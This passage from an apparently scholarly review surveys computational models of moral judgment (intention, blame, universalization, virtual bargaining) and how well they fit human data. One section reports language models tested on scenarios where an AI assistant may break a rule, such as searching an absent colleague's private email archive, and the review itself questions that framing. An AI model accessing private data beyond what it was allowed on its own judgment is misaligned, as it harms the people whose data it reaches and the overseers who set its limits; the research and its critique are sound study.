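The paper covers a "loop" case with the same causal structure as the footbridge case, which it does not cover. In the loop case, the side track leads back to the five, and the trolley will stop only if it hits the man. If the model deletes the man's death from either diagram, the agent still acts. If it deletes the collision, nothing stops the trolley, so the agent has no reason to act. The agent therefore intends to hit the man but not to kill him, which agrees with the act tree.

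The test applies to whole plans as well as single acts. In another of the paper's cases, throwing a switch saves one person but sends the trolley towards five others, and a second switch can then divert it onto an empty track. The model treats the first throw as part of a plan in which nobody dies, even though the throw looks terrible if judged by its immediate effect.

An observer also has to guess what the agent values. The model generates many possible agents, keeps those who would have done what this agent did, and calculates what share of them intended harm. With the published settings, about 81.2% of possible agents value the people on both tracks, and about 4.3% value those on the main track but want those on the side track dead. Leaving aside the model's random noise, only these two kinds of agent would turn the trolley from five people towards one, so the probability that the agent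 intended harm is 4.3/(81.2 + 4.3), or about 5%.

The final score combines this probability, $p$, with the number of lives saved minus the number lost, $\Delta$:

$$P(\text{permissible}) = 0.8\,\sigma\big(7(0.3-p)\big) + 0.2\,\sigma(0.3\,\Delta)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic curve, and the weights 0.8 and 0.2 make intention count for more than lives. On the footbridge $p$ is 1, provided that being hit by a trolley counts as harm even without the death. The formula then gives these scores:

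| Case | $p$ | $\Delta$ | Intention only | Lives only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 0.05 | 4 | 85% | 77% | 84% |
| Footbridge | 1 | 4 | 1% | 77% | 16% |

The combined score reproduces the majority for turning the trolley and the minority for pushing. It would also give the loop case 16%, which is probably too low. People find the loop case less acceptable than the ordinary side track. Both cases involve a switch, so pushing can't be the only thing people object to. But Greene finds that disapproval is especially strong when an agent uses harm as a means and also applies personal force, roughly by pushing the victim. The model has no input for personal force. Adding one might improve its predictions, but Greene points out that people don't ordinarily regard personal force as morally relevant.

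### How well the intention model fits

Kleiman-Weiner and his colleagues tested the model on 100 online participants, who read about a man called Hank throwing the switch. The 11 versions of the story put one, two or five strangers, or Hank's brother, on each track. Participants answered yes or no on whether the act was permissible, whether Hank did it to kill the people on the side track, and whether he did it to avoid killing those on the main track. They also rated whether Hank believed that all lives count equally or that only loved ones matter.

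The model's predictions correlated with the average answers at 0.97, and a version with three adjustable settings instead of five reached 0.95. For permissibility, the paper plots the full model against one that uses only intention and one that uses only the number of lives, but doesn't give separate correlations for them. The lives-only model counts Hank's brother as one life like any other, so it gives the same score to killing two strangers to save him as to killing two strangers to save one stranger. But participants found the first act permissible and the second highly impermissible.

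A correlation of 0.97 is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers had five settings to adjust and only 11 situations. The experiment shows that people suspect a bad motive when an act kills more people than it saves, and that they allow for loyalty to a brother. The more important limitation is that all 11 situations used the ordinary side track, so the experiment doesn't test whether people distinguish a means from a side effect, which is how the model separates the switch case from the footbridge case. For that, the paper relies on an earlier finding about the loop case.

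### Degrees of blame

Whether an act was permissible is a different question from how much blame the agent deserves for a particular result. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define blame by comparing the act with what else the agent could have done. For an act $a$, an alternative $a'$ and a bad outcome, let $\delta$ be how much more likely $a$ made the outcome than $a'$ would have (or 0 if $a$ made it less likely). The degree of blameworthiness relative to that alternative is

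$$\delta \times \frac{N - \max(c(a') - c(a),\,0)}{N}$$

where $c$ is the cost of an act to the agent. The number $N$ must be larger than any of the costs, and a larger $N$ makes cost less of an excuse. The agent's overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest value across all alternatives.

Suppose a swimmer will drown with probability 0.9 if a passer-by walks on, and 0.2 if the passer-by goes in, so $\delta$ is 0.7. Let walking on cost nothing and $N$ be 10:

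- A rescue that costs 1, such as wet clothes: 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63
- A rescue that costs 9, such as grave danger: 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07

In both trolley cases, the man dies if the agent acts and lives otherwise, so the agent's degree of blameworthiness for the death is 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore need a separate definition of intention. Their definition depends on whether the agent would still have acted if the outcome were going to happen anyway, and it usually gives the same result as the deletion test.

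A model's judgment of intention also depends heavily on how the causal diagram is drawn. If the loop case has separate variables for the trolley hitting the man and for his death, the agent intends only the collision. If a single variable covers both, the agent intends the death. One defence of the single variable is that it suits someone who cannot even imagine hitting the man without killing him. This is reasonable, but it means that two competent modellers can reach opposite answers about the same act.

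A drunk driver may sincerely believe that an accident is unlikely, and a doctor who never read a drug's warnings may believe that it is safe. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge them by the probabilities they should have assigned, so someone must also decide what those probabilities were.

The definition also has trouble with groups. If every fisherman justifiably expects the others to overfish, each has little blame for the collapse of the stock, because stopping alone would hardly have helped. But the group, considered as a single agent, has a degree of blame close to 1. The authors suggest that an older measure by Halpern and Hana Chockler could help divide this blame. It gives a voter responsibility $1/(1+k)$, where $k$ is how many other votes would have to change before that voter's choice became decisive. Each winning voter has a responsibility of 1 in a 6–5 vote and 1/6 in an 11–0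 vote. The researchers drew these definitions from well-known puzzle cases and did not fit them to people's ratings.

### Replaying events without the agent

*Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition* (Gerstenberg, 2024) argues that people judge causes by imagining how events would have gone if something had been different. To do this, they need a mental model of the world and the ability to change something in it and play out the consequences. For colliding billiard balls, researchers use a physics engine as the mental model. They remove a ball or shift it slightly, run the scene again with some randomness, and use the results to predict how strongly people will agree that the ball was a cause.

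Removing a person from a scene is less straightforward because someone else might have stepped in. The model in Wu and Gerstenberg's *If not me, then who?* simulates replacements and estimates how likely the outcome would have been to change. It assigns less responsibility to someone who was easy to replace. Suppose two colleagues would each have done the same thing, and each was independently available half the time. At least one would have been available 75% of the time, so replacing the person changes the outcome in only 25% of simulations.

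Responsibility also depends on what an action reveals about the person. Gerstenberg and colleagues (2018) ran three experiments that varied how expected an action was and how much difference it made, in scenarios about goalkeepers, game-show contestants and gardeners. *A computational model of responsibility judgments from counterfactual simulations and intention inferences* (Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg, 2023) combines causal role and intention in one model of players moving around a grid. The same planning program simulates what one player would have done without the other and infers whether the other meant to help or hinder. If a player clears a path for someone who would have reached the goal anyway, the player gets little credit from the causal part of the model but more from the intention part.

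A 2026 paper by Wu extends this approach in three experiments. In one, a player helps or hinders another by changing the physical environment. In another, a player can influence someone by signalling an intention, sometimes without touching anything. The third examines how responsible people hold the player who was helped or hindered, given what that player had learned from an earlier encounter. In all three, a model that combined intention with causal role matched people's judgments best, so neither factor seems to be enough alone.

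### Who supplies the diagram

All of these models start from a description of the situation that already contains much of the relevant moral information:

| Model | What it needs | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Moral grammar | Causes, good and bad effects, the agent's aim | Theorists, who drew trees from written stories |
| Intention and permissibility | An influence diagram, the value of each life, likely motives and norms | Researchers, who drew the diagram and chose the settings |
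| Degree of blameworthiness | A causal model, probabilities, values, costs, alternative acts | The modeller |
| Counterfactual simulation of players | The rules of the environment, the players' possible goals, a planning program | Researchers, who had designed the environment |

The participants in Hank's case read only a story and had to work out the causes and motives themselves. *Computational Approaches to Morality* says that models of moral judgment are rare partly because causal reasoning and understanding other minds are difficult.

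Researchers have automated some of this work. Cushman describes experiments in which participants watched a figure walk around obstacles and guessed where it was going. A program using Bayes' rule matched their guesses well, but it already had a map and a list of possible destinations. *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models* (2024) shows how to infer intentions from data once a causal model is available. An AI system reading about a new situation would also have to build the causal model, which is a separate problem from judging the act. A mistake in the causal model could reverse the verdict even if the moral rules were correct, as the two diagrams of the loop case show.

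## How do models predict what people would agree to?

People object to some acts that harm nobody and involve no bad intention. For example, one person who skips an election almost certainly doesn't change the result, and few people abstain in order to cause harm. A model that weighs harm against benefit would classify abstaining as acceptable, and so would a model that checks for bad intentions. People who object to abstaining often ask what would happen if everybody did the same.

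Several models treat some moral judgments as estimates of what people would agree to. The idea comes from contractualism, a family of moral theories in which an act is permissible if the people it affects would accept it under fair conditions. The models use this idea to describe how people judge, and the description could be accurate even if contractualism is wrong about ethics.

### If everyone felt free to do it

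Universalization means judging an act by asking what would happen if everyone who wanted to do it felt free to. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) tested it on "threshold problems", in which an act is harmless if a few people do it but harms everyone if many do. In their main example, 20 people on holiday fish in a lake, and a new hook would let each of them catch far more. Nothing bad happens if fewer than three people use it, but if more than seven do, the fish population will collapse by the end of the summer. John, one of the 20, wants to use the hook.

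The words "felt free to" are important. If everyone became a dentist, society would collapse, but this doesn't make dentistry wrong, because most people don't want to be dentists. The model therefore counts only the interested people, meaning those who would do the act if they thought it was allowed. If $n_i$ is their number and $U(n)$ is everyone's total welfare when $n$ people act, then

$$P(\text{acceptable}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\tau(U(0)-U(n_i))+\beta}}$$

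where $\tau$ is how strongly welfare affects the judgment and $\beta$ is a general leaning towards disapproval (or towards approval, if it is negative). Suppose, with invented numbers, that welfare is 0 if nobody uses the hook, 0.5 if only John does and −3 if all 20 do. With $\tau = 1$ and $\beta = -1$:

- Only John is interested: P = 1/(1 + e^−1.5) ≈ 0.82
- All 20 are interested: P = 1/(1 + e^2) ≈ 0.12

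If the other 19 have decided not to use the hook, John's act has the same effect in both cases. A model based on actual outcomes would predict 82% for both.

The experiments used this difference. In one, about 600 people judged John's act in a story where either none of the other fishers wanted the hook, or all of them wanted it but had decided against it to protect the fish. In both versions, John knew that nobody else would use it. In another experiment, 250 people read a story where everyone was interested in the hook but the other fishers were committed to traditional fishing. Half read that heavy use would wipe out the fish, and the rest read that it would do no damage. The other fishers did not know about the danger, so their restraint was the same in both versions.

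| Model | What it asks | More people interested | Heavy use becomes harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | What will John's act change? | No effect | No effect |
| Pessimistic outcome | What will it change if everyone interested also acts? | No effect | No effect |
| Rule | Is there a rule against it? | No effect | No effect |
| Norm | How many people seem to oppose it? | Approval falls | No effect |
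| Universalization | What if everyone interested felt free to act? | Approval falls | Approval falls |
| Participants | | 76% → 44% | 93% → 51% |

The pessimistic model predicts no effect because 19 other hooks would already have destroyed the fish, so John's hook would make no difference. Only universalization predicts both drops in approval.

People also seem to consider everyone's welfare when they universalize. In another version, John runs a tour boat and wants to use a new motor oil that would kill the fish if many people used it. John would lose nothing if the fish died, but participants were still less likely to approve when the fishermen were also interested in using the oil (42% compared with 71%). This counts against a reading of Kant in which an act is wrong because everyone doing it would defeat the actor's own purpose.

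Levine and colleagues tested the equation by having each participant judge John when 0, 2, 7, 8, 13 and 19 other people were interested in using the hook. Some participants were told that the fish would die out once seven people used it, and others that this would happen once 13 did. Across all six numbers, 55% of participants always approved and 18% always disapproved. The other 27% changed their answers, and their approval fell mostly where the number of interested people crossed the threshold they had been given. The researchers fitted the equation only to this last group, which was probably fewer than 100 people, because half of the 700 recruits had failed comprehension questions.

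The fit improved when the researchers replaced the idealised welfare curve with ratings from a separate group of people (an Akaike information criterion of 609 instead of 621, where lower is better). Both versions use universalization, so this doesn't show how the equation compares with a rival model. The stronger evidence is that approval fell at different points for the two thresholds, even though the researchers used the same $\tau$ and $\beta$ for both.

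As with the wartime bombing choices, the average can combine very different groups. If no one was more likely to approve when more people were interested, about 44% would approve in both versions of the first experiment, 24% in neither, and 32% only when the others were not interested. Children aged 4 to 11 judged similar stories about taking stones from a path. 79% of them gave the same answer to both versions, but most of the rest changed their answer in the direction that universalization predicts.

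As with the causal diagrams, the researchers supplied the model's inputs, which were how many people are interested in doing the act and how many would have to do it to cause harm. An AI system would need these inputs and would also need to describe the act at the right level of generality. John's principle could be "anyone may use the hook" or "anyone named John may use the hook", and the second is harmless if everyone follows it. Levine and colleagues leave open how people choose between such principles.

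### Imagining the neighbour's consent

*Contractualist Moral Cognition*, a review of this research, groups universalization with virtual bargaining because both involve working out what people could agree to. In virtual bargaining, the imagined agreement is between particular people. In *When rules are over-ruled*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) used virtual bargaining to explain when people think breaking a rule is acceptable.

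In the story, a wealthy stranger offers a man called Hank money to damage his neighbour's property. The offer ranged from $100 to $1 million, and in one version the stranger instead threatened the life of Hank's son. The ten kinds of damage ranged from painting the mailbox blue to demolishing the house. Each of 360 participants saw one offer and considered all ten kinds of damage. Another 100 people estimated the smallest payment Hank would accept for the same damage to his own property.

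According to the theory, Hank may accept if the money would cover what the neighbour would demand. The researchers used the 90th percentile of the estimated demands, an amount that should satisfy almost anyone. Leaving out the threat, their fitted model was

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = b + 0.136\,\ln(\text{offer}) - 0.212\,\ln(\text{demand})$$

where $P$ is the share of people who approve and $b$ is a constant. If the logarithms are natural ones, as written here, multiplying the offer by ten multiplies the odds of approval by about 1.37, and multiplying the demand by ten multiplies them by about 0.61. If 25% of people accept some kind of damage for $100, the model predicts that about 54% will accept it for $1 million.

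In this equation, approval rises with the offer and falls with the damage. A utilitarian would predict the same pattern, and so would a theory in which Hank cares somewhat about his neighbour. The equation does not simulate a negotiation, but *Resource-Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment* (Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has since moved towards a model of the bargaining process itself.

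Most participants (59.7%) rejected every case they saw, and seemed to be applying a strict rule about other people's property rather than bargaining. Excluding them lowers the coefficient on the offer from 0.136 to 0.073. Each participant saw only one offer, so much of the offer's apparent effect may come from how many people refused everything at each offer.

The better evidence for bargaining comes from what participants thought Hank should pay the neighbour if he accepted the offer. Many chose an even split. Others chose amounts close to the neighbour's likely demand, as long as the offer was large enough to cover it. A utilitarian preference for spreading the money would explain only the even split, and simple concern for the neighbour would explain only the second pattern.

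A mixture of those two theories could still produce both patterns, so the researchers ran another experiment. A stranger offers Hank $1 million to paint the house of someone called Steve, whom Hank has never met and can't reach. Hank has also read about Carol, whose house painters recently repainted by accident. The 163 participants chose the most morally acceptable option:

| Option | Share |
|---|---|
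| Accept and pay only Steve | 42.3% |
| Refuse | 41.7% |
| Accept and keep everything | 3.7% |
| Accept and give the money to charity | 1.8% |
| Accept and pay only Carol | 0% |

Most of the rest wanted Hank to pay both. A utilitarian should prefer giving the money to charity, where it would probably do more good, and general concern for others gives no reason to favour Steve over Carol. Bargaining does give a reason, because Hank needs only Steve's consent. An ordinary rule that people must pay for damage they cause would also favour Steve, but it wouldn't explain why he should get half of the million.

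A third experiment makes the rule about damages less convincing. Hank's neighbour was either reasonable and likely to agree, or so protective of his house that he would probably refuse even if the deal left him better off. A first run with 145 people was inconclusive. In a second run with 582, people were clearly more likely to favour painting the house and sharing the money when the neighbour was reasonable. A duty to pay for damage would apply to both neighbours, but the protective one might suffer more from the painting, so part of the difference could reflect harm instead of consent. An earlier study, Levine (2018), also provides some direct evidence of bargaining, because participants reasoned explicitly by imagining a bargain between the people affected.

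Levine and colleagues suggest that some of the people who refused everything may have been bargaining too. These people may have assumed that the neighbour would be outraged, or cared a lot about people following rules. This is possible, but it makes the theory harder to test, since both approval and refusal can then count as bargaining. Levine and colleagues propose separating these explanations by telling participants that the neighbour would happily accept the deal. Someone who was imagining an outraged neighbour should then change their answer, while someone following a strict rule should not.

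### When people may jump a queue

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) studied everyday rule-breaking in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* They asked 301 people about 25 reasons for cutting into a line at a deli, a bathroom or airport security. For example, a customer might have dropped a spoon or urgently need sugar because of diabetes. Participants said whether cutting was acceptable and rated its effects on the person cutting, on people at different points in the line and on everyone in line combined. They also rated how much better or worse off people would be if everyone in the same situation cut in.

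Approval varied gradually between the cases. A rule such as "you may cut in if you don't want the main service" would have divided them much more sharply. The rating about everyone cutting in correlated most strongly with people's verdicts. The benefit to the person cutting in had no clear influence, which is surprising if people are weighing everyone's gains and losses.

The correlation does not prove that people universalize to reach a verdict. Someone who already thinks that fetching a spoon is fine will probably also say that little harm would follow if everyone did it. The order of the questions made no detectable difference. Awad and colleagues suggest that people had already considered what would happen if everyone did it when they judged, but people could also have adjusted their ratings to match their verdicts.

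The researchers built these ratings into a model with three layers. It estimates the effects of cutting in from the place and the reason, then uses those estimates to reach a verdict. Some verdicts can also depend directly on the place, and this direct link represents quick judgments by rule. The journal version, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2024), reports that the model outperformed standard machine learning, but the results in a later summary, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2025), show that it tied with the best general-purpose method, XGBoost, at 78.7% accuracy. The model trained in 22 milliseconds, compared with 109 for XGBoost. Because it learned its table of verdicts by taking the most common answer in the data, its accuracy provides little evidence about whether people were thinking about agreement.

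### Choosing between a rule and a bargain

Resource-rational contractualism holds that people follow rules, even though they can imagine a negotiation, because rules take less effort. A rule approximates the agreement people would reach, and a better method is worth using only when the improvement justifies the extra work.

In their paper on AI alignment, Levine and colleagues rank methods by effort. Holding a real negotiation is the most accurate and takes the most effort. Virtual bargaining takes less, and universalization takes less still because it assumes that everyone follows the same policy. Applying a stored rule takes the least. They place RLHF near this low-effort end, since it can be seen as matching a new case to cases that people have already judged.

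The paper proposes a measure of the ideal agreement that comes from the mathematician John Nash. Let $\Delta u_i(x)$ be how much person $i$ gains from arrangement $x$, compared with having no agreement. The best arrangement is the one with the highest product of everyone's gains:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{N} \Delta u_i(x)$$

Multiplying the gains gives a higher score when the same total is split more evenly. Gains of 4 and 4 score 16, while gains of 8 and 0 score 0. The formula must require that nobody loses, because two losses would also multiply to a positive number.

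Suppose a stranger offers Hank $1,000 to paint his neighbour's mailbox, and the neighbour would accept this for $200 or more. Let each $100 count as one unit of welfare:

| What Hank does | Hank's gain | Neighbour's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule and refuses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paints and pays $200 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Paints and pays $500 | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Paints and pays $600 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

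Hank refuses if he follows the rule, but if he bargains, he paints the mailbox and pays the neighbour $600. Some participants in the property study thought that Hank should pay only what the neighbour would demand. That payment scores zero in the formula because it leaves the neighbour no better off, so the formula's ideal is not quite what some people say is fair.

An AI system also has to decide which method to use. It should choose the method $m$ that maximises the expected benefit minus the cost:

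$$\max_{m}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{i=1}^{N} \Delta u_i(x_m) - C(m,x_m)\right]$$

Here $x_m$ is the arrangement the method produces, and $C$ measures the computing, storage and information from people that the method requires. Suppose $C$ is 0.5 for using the rule and 4 for simulating a bargain. For the $1,000 offer, the rule scores 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and bargaining scores 16 − 4 = 12, so bargaining is the better choice. If the offer is $300, the best deal gives each person $50. Bargaining then scores 0.5 × 0.5 − 4 = −3.75, so the rule is better.

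The system has to make this choice before the bargain's outcome is available, so the formula uses an expected value. If the system estimates that only one request in ten leads to a deal worth 16 and the others lead to nothing, bargaining scores 1.6 − 4 = −2.4 on average. The system should then follow the rule unless it detects something unusual.

However, the formula's recommendation depends on the units used. If the same $300 offer is worked out in dollars, the gains multiply to 50 × 50 = 2,500, while the costs become $400 for bargaining and $50 for the rule. Bargaining then scores 2,100 and the rule −50, which reverses the recommendation. This happens because multiplying two people's gains squares the units, but the formula then subtracts a cost that is not squared. With two people, taking the square root of the product would fix this. Levine and colleagues present the formula as only one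 possible way to express the idea, and it would need a repair of this kind before a system could optimise it.

The right choice also depends on who is reasoning. A negotiation that would exhaust a person might use very little of a computer's capacity, so a system with ample computing power should abandon rules more often than people do. In *Bounded Morality*, Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) similarly argue that a system that directly imitates human judgments could reproduce the limits of human thinking. On this view, a model of how people choose between methods would be more useful to an AI system than a record of their verdicts.

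### Asking language models to bargain

Levine and colleagues tested whether instructions could make language models reason in these ways. They wrote 240 cases about AI agents with help from the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the 120 hard cases, breaking a rule does slight harm and benefits everyone involved. In one, an AI assistant can save a project only by retrieving a work email from the private archive of Chloe, a team member who is away and unreachable. If the project succeeds, the team will share $1.2 million in bonuses, and Chloe will keep her job for at least two years. In the 120 easy cases, breaking the rule does more harm and benefits only one side slightly, so following the rule and bargaining lead to the same decision.

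Four models from 2025 (DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and o4-mini) answered each case under four sets of instructions. The researchers measured effort by the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that a model generated.

| Instructions | Easy cases | Hard cases | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only yes or no | Almost always correct | Fairly accurate | Very few |
| Apply the most obvious rules | Almost always correct | Low accuracy | Few |
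| Simulate a negotiation | Almost always correct | Almost always correct | Most |
| Choose between rules and negotiation | Almost always correct | Between rules and negotiation | More on hard cases |

The last set of instructions told the models to apply a rule if the case was ordinary or the stakes were low, and to simulate a bargain if the case was unusual and the stakes were at least moderate. It did not ask them to calculate the formula. These instructions helped o4-mini, the smallest model, the most. In Chloe's case, DeepSeek R1 refused to retrieve the email when it gave a bare answer or applied rules, but agreed under the other two sets of instructions.

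The researchers in this experiment decided which answers counted as correct based on mutual benefit, so the correct answer was to break the rule in every hard case and keep it in every easy one. The bargaining instructions told the models to treat the result of the imagined negotiation as the moral answer and to ignore other ideas about morality. The rule instructions told them not to consider overall welfare. The scores therefore show that language models can follow the theory when someone explains it to them, but not that the theory matches people's judgments.

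The model may not match people's judgments in cases like these. The researchers developed their instructions on stories about Hank, in which the right answer to every hard case was to accept at least $1 million for trivial damage. In the earlier experiment with Steve's house, 41.7% of people thought Hank should refuse $1 million.

The models were also told to assume that their decision would not set a precedent. This may be reasonable for Hank, who is unlikely to meet another mysterious stranger, but it is much less reasonable for an AI assistant, because many copies of the same system could face similar choices every day. Chloe might agree to a single search of her archive but object to a policy that lets every assistant search private files whenever it predicts that the owner would consent. Universalization evaluates that policy, so it could forbid a search that a one-off bargain would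 allow.

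## How well have the models been tested on people?

Universalization and virtual bargaining can give opposite verdicts on the same act, so anyone choosing a learning target needs to know how well each model predicts people's judgments. The table summarises tests of the main models fitted to people's answers. Held-out cases are those used only to check a model, not to fit it. The last row covers a model that Kim and co-workers built for the Moral Machine survey. Sivill (2019), in *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, refitted it to choices from a driving simulator.

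| Model | Cases | People | Result | Held-out cases? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences, norms and inaction (CNI) | 24 or 48 versions of dilemmas | Samples from four continents | Adequate fit in most studies | No |
| Wartime trade-off function | 21 per version of the story | 1,745 | 71% of people fully consistent | No |
| Intention and permissibility | 11 | 100 | 0.97 correlation with average answers | No |
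| Universalization | 12 | About 95, out of 350 | Akaike score of 609 | No |
| Virtual bargaining | 50 | 300 | Offer and demand both affect approval | No |
| Driving dilemmas | 24 per person | 201 | 82% accuracy | New dataset, but refitted |

In the first five rows, no fitted equation was tested on cases outside the data used to fit it. The universalization model came closest, because a single pair of settings had to fit the data for two different thresholds at which the fish population collapses.

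The model's Akaike score is hard to interpret alone because this measure only ranks models fitted to the same data. About 95 people gave six answers each, or about 570 in total. If the score covers each answer separately, it implies that the model typically assigned a probability of roughly 0.59 to the answer a person gave, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss. So the model's curve can closely follow the group's average approval while giving only a little information about what any one person will answer.

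### Correlation is not agreement

A correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. It ignores whether the numbers are the right size. In this invented example, two models predict what share of people will approve of six acts:

| Act | People who approve | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 98% | 93% |
| B | 90% | 95% | 91% |
| C | 60% | 40% | 79% |
| D | 40% | 60% | 71% |
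| E | 10% | 5% | 59% |
| F | 5% | 2% | 57% |
| **Correlation with people** | | **0.95** | **1.00** |
| **Average error** | | **9 points** | **26 points** |

Model X predicts the wrong majority answer on both contested acts, C and D. Its correlation is still 0.95 because almost all the variation in people's answers comes from the four acts on which people mostly agree, and any sensible model will get those right. C and D account for less than 3% of the variation. A test set full of easy cases therefore produces a high correlation even when the model fails on the contested cases, which are the ones someone might want a model for.

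Model Y is much worse, despite its perfect correlation. It ranks the acts correctly but predicts that most people will approve of each act, including one that 95% reject. An AI system that used Model Y to decide what is acceptable would permit everything on the list.

Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a similar result for language models. The research, led by Matthew Grizzard, compared ratings of 60 situations by two older OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, with average ratings from 940 people. The language models' ratings correlated highly with the human averages but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The language models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did and bad acts as worse. One of them used only nine different scores for all 60 situations and the other used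 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. These are general-purpose systems rather than cognitive models, but a high correlation could hide the same errors in either.

The intention model's correlation of 0.97 also comes from only 11 situations. Even if Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues had drawn those situations at random and had no settings to adjust, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.89 to 0.99.

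Averaging also makes prediction easier. In the property study, Levine and colleagues fitted their equation to 50 averages, each taken from 60 people's responses to one combination of a cash offer and a type of damage. Averaging cancels out most of the differences between people, so an equation could match all 50 averages while describing very few of the participants. Those differences were large, since more than half of the participants rejected every case they saw.

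Average error in percentage points, reported separately for contested cases, would be more useful than a correlation. So would the probability the model gave to each person's actual answer.

### The same people, asked again

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested whether people's answers stay the same for long enough to serve as a target. They asked online participants to choose between pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the 60 questions in each session were repeated every time, with the patients and their features reordered so that participants would be less likely to recognise the questions. The first study kept 19 of 30 recruits and the second kept 52 of 82, because many did not complete enough sessions.

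The researchers designed three of the six questions to be easy and three to be controversial. One controversial question in the second study had these patients:

- Patient A would gain 10 years of life, has one elderly dependent, has waited 5 years, would work 20 hours a week and is underweight.
- Patient B would gain 20 years of life, has no elderly dependents, has waited 3 years, would work 40 hours a week and is obese.

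Participants chose A 52.9% of the time. The researchers measured stability as the share of presentations on which a person gave their own more frequent answer. Average stability was 86.4% on this question, 85.8% and 87.9% on the other two controversial questions, and at least 99% on the easy ones. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time to all six questions.

These figures slightly overstate how settled people are. Someone who answered 20 presentations by tossing a coin would score about 59% on average, because one side usually comes up more often than the other.

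The highest accuracy a model can reach therefore varies by question. If a person has average stability on the question above, even a perfect model of them would be right only about 86% of the time. A model that repeated one of their earlier answers would match a new one about 77% of the time. On the easy questions the maximum is close to 100%, so an overall accuracy of, say, 90% could be excellent or poor depending on how many hard questions the test includes.

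A model that makes one prediction for everybody has a much lower ceiling, about 53% on this question. The gap between 53% and 86% comes from lasting disagreement between people, which accounts for more of the unpredictability here than people changing their minds. A separate model for each person could remove that gap, but an AI system would still have to decide whose answer to act on.

### Do people's values change, or only their answers?

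Participants did not seem to give inconsistent answers out of carelessness. In the second study, a window asked them to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. On the controversial questions, they took longer when they gave their less usual answer. For patients A and B, they averaged 13.7 seconds for less usual answers and 9.1 seconds for usual ones.

Close calls better explain why people changed their answers. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature and used the weights to score both patients. On the controversial questions, people answered more consistently when their scores for the two patients were further apart (a correlation of 0.43). This evidence is slightly circular because answers to the repeated questions were among those used to estimate the weights, so someone who wavered on a question would tend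 to get similar scores for its two patients.

The researchers also looked for changes in how people decided. They fitted a separate model to each session and checked how often two models of the same person made the same prediction across all possible pairs of patients. For comparison, they did this with simulated participants who always followed one fixed list of priorities, such as choosing whoever had waited longer and then, if that was equal, whoever had more dependents. These are the averages for random forests, a general-purpose method that combines many decision trees:

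| Models compared | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated participant, different sessions | 88% | 89% |
| Same real person, different sessions | 81% | 80% |
| Different real people, all sessions combined | 75% | 73% |

The top row shows that two models can disagree on more than one pair in ten even when the decision rule never changes, because one session contains too few answers to identify the rule. Models of real people agreed even less. Boerstler and colleagues take the difference as evidence that people change their decision-making model between sessions. But it could also arise if people's weights stay fixed and they choose somewhat randomly when two patients are close. The simulated participants' choices had no such randomness, so the comparison can't separate these explanations.

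The researchers were surprised that people agreed with themselves only about six points more than with others. But the comparison probably understates how much people resemble their earlier selves. The models used to compare different people were trained on all of each person's sessions, while those used to compare a person with themselves were trained on one session each and so contained more random error.

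If people have fixed weights and waver on close calls, the value-learning target can stay fixed as long as it is a probability. For a person who chooses patient A 55% of the time, a model that predicts 55% is correct, and a system trained on the single label "A" has learned something false. If the weights change, a model fitted this week will be partly out of date next week. Boerstler and colleagues point out that the hard questions are the most informative about where a person draws the line, so a developer cannot avoid the problem by dropping them. When the stakes are high, they recommend asking the same people the same questions on several occasions.

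People also change their answers to moral questions that aren't about kidneys. Boerstler and colleagues cite earlier research on sacrificial dilemmas, such as the trolley problem, in which 8–20% of participants reversed their verdict on whether to sacrifice some people to save others. The CNI scores for consequences and norms seem more stable, with correlations above 0.8 after a month. But these correlations show only that people kept roughly the same rank, so they would be just as high if everyone had become less concerned with norms by the same amount. The correlation for inaction (0.41) may be lower mostly because inaction was measured poorly. Gawronski and Ng report that responses to the items behind that score were not very consistent with one another even within a single session.

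### Hypothetical answers and real choices

Most of the cases in the table are imaginary, so participants' answers hurt nobody. In 2018 Dries Bostyn and colleagues tested whether people's answers to hypothetical dilemmas predict their behaviour. Participants believed that five mice were about to receive a painful electric shock, and that pressing a button would send the shock to a single mouse instead. No mouse actually received a shock. People's answers to the hypothetical dilemmas did not predict whether they pressed the button, although they did predict some of what people thought and felt about the decision. Other participants, who only imagined the mice, were about twice as likely to choose not to press the button.

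Dillon Plunkett and Joshua Greene replied in 2019 that the team had overlooked evidence linking hypothetical answers to behaviour. They also argued that trolley dilemmas are mainly meant to reveal how people think, so they shouldn't be judged by how well they predict conduct. The second argument is a reasonable defence of the dilemmas as a tool for psychologists, but it is less useful to a developer who wants to use the answers to predict what people would do.

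The mouse result is also limited because each person made only one real choice, which is a noisy measure, and the dilemmas used to predict it were mostly about people. Yu and colleagues describe a general problem with comparing different tasks. If trolley judgments don't correlate with choices about real shocks, the large differences between the two tasks may be the cause. They propose studying judgment and conduct in the same task. The harm-aversion model has an advantage because its main experiments used real money and real pain.

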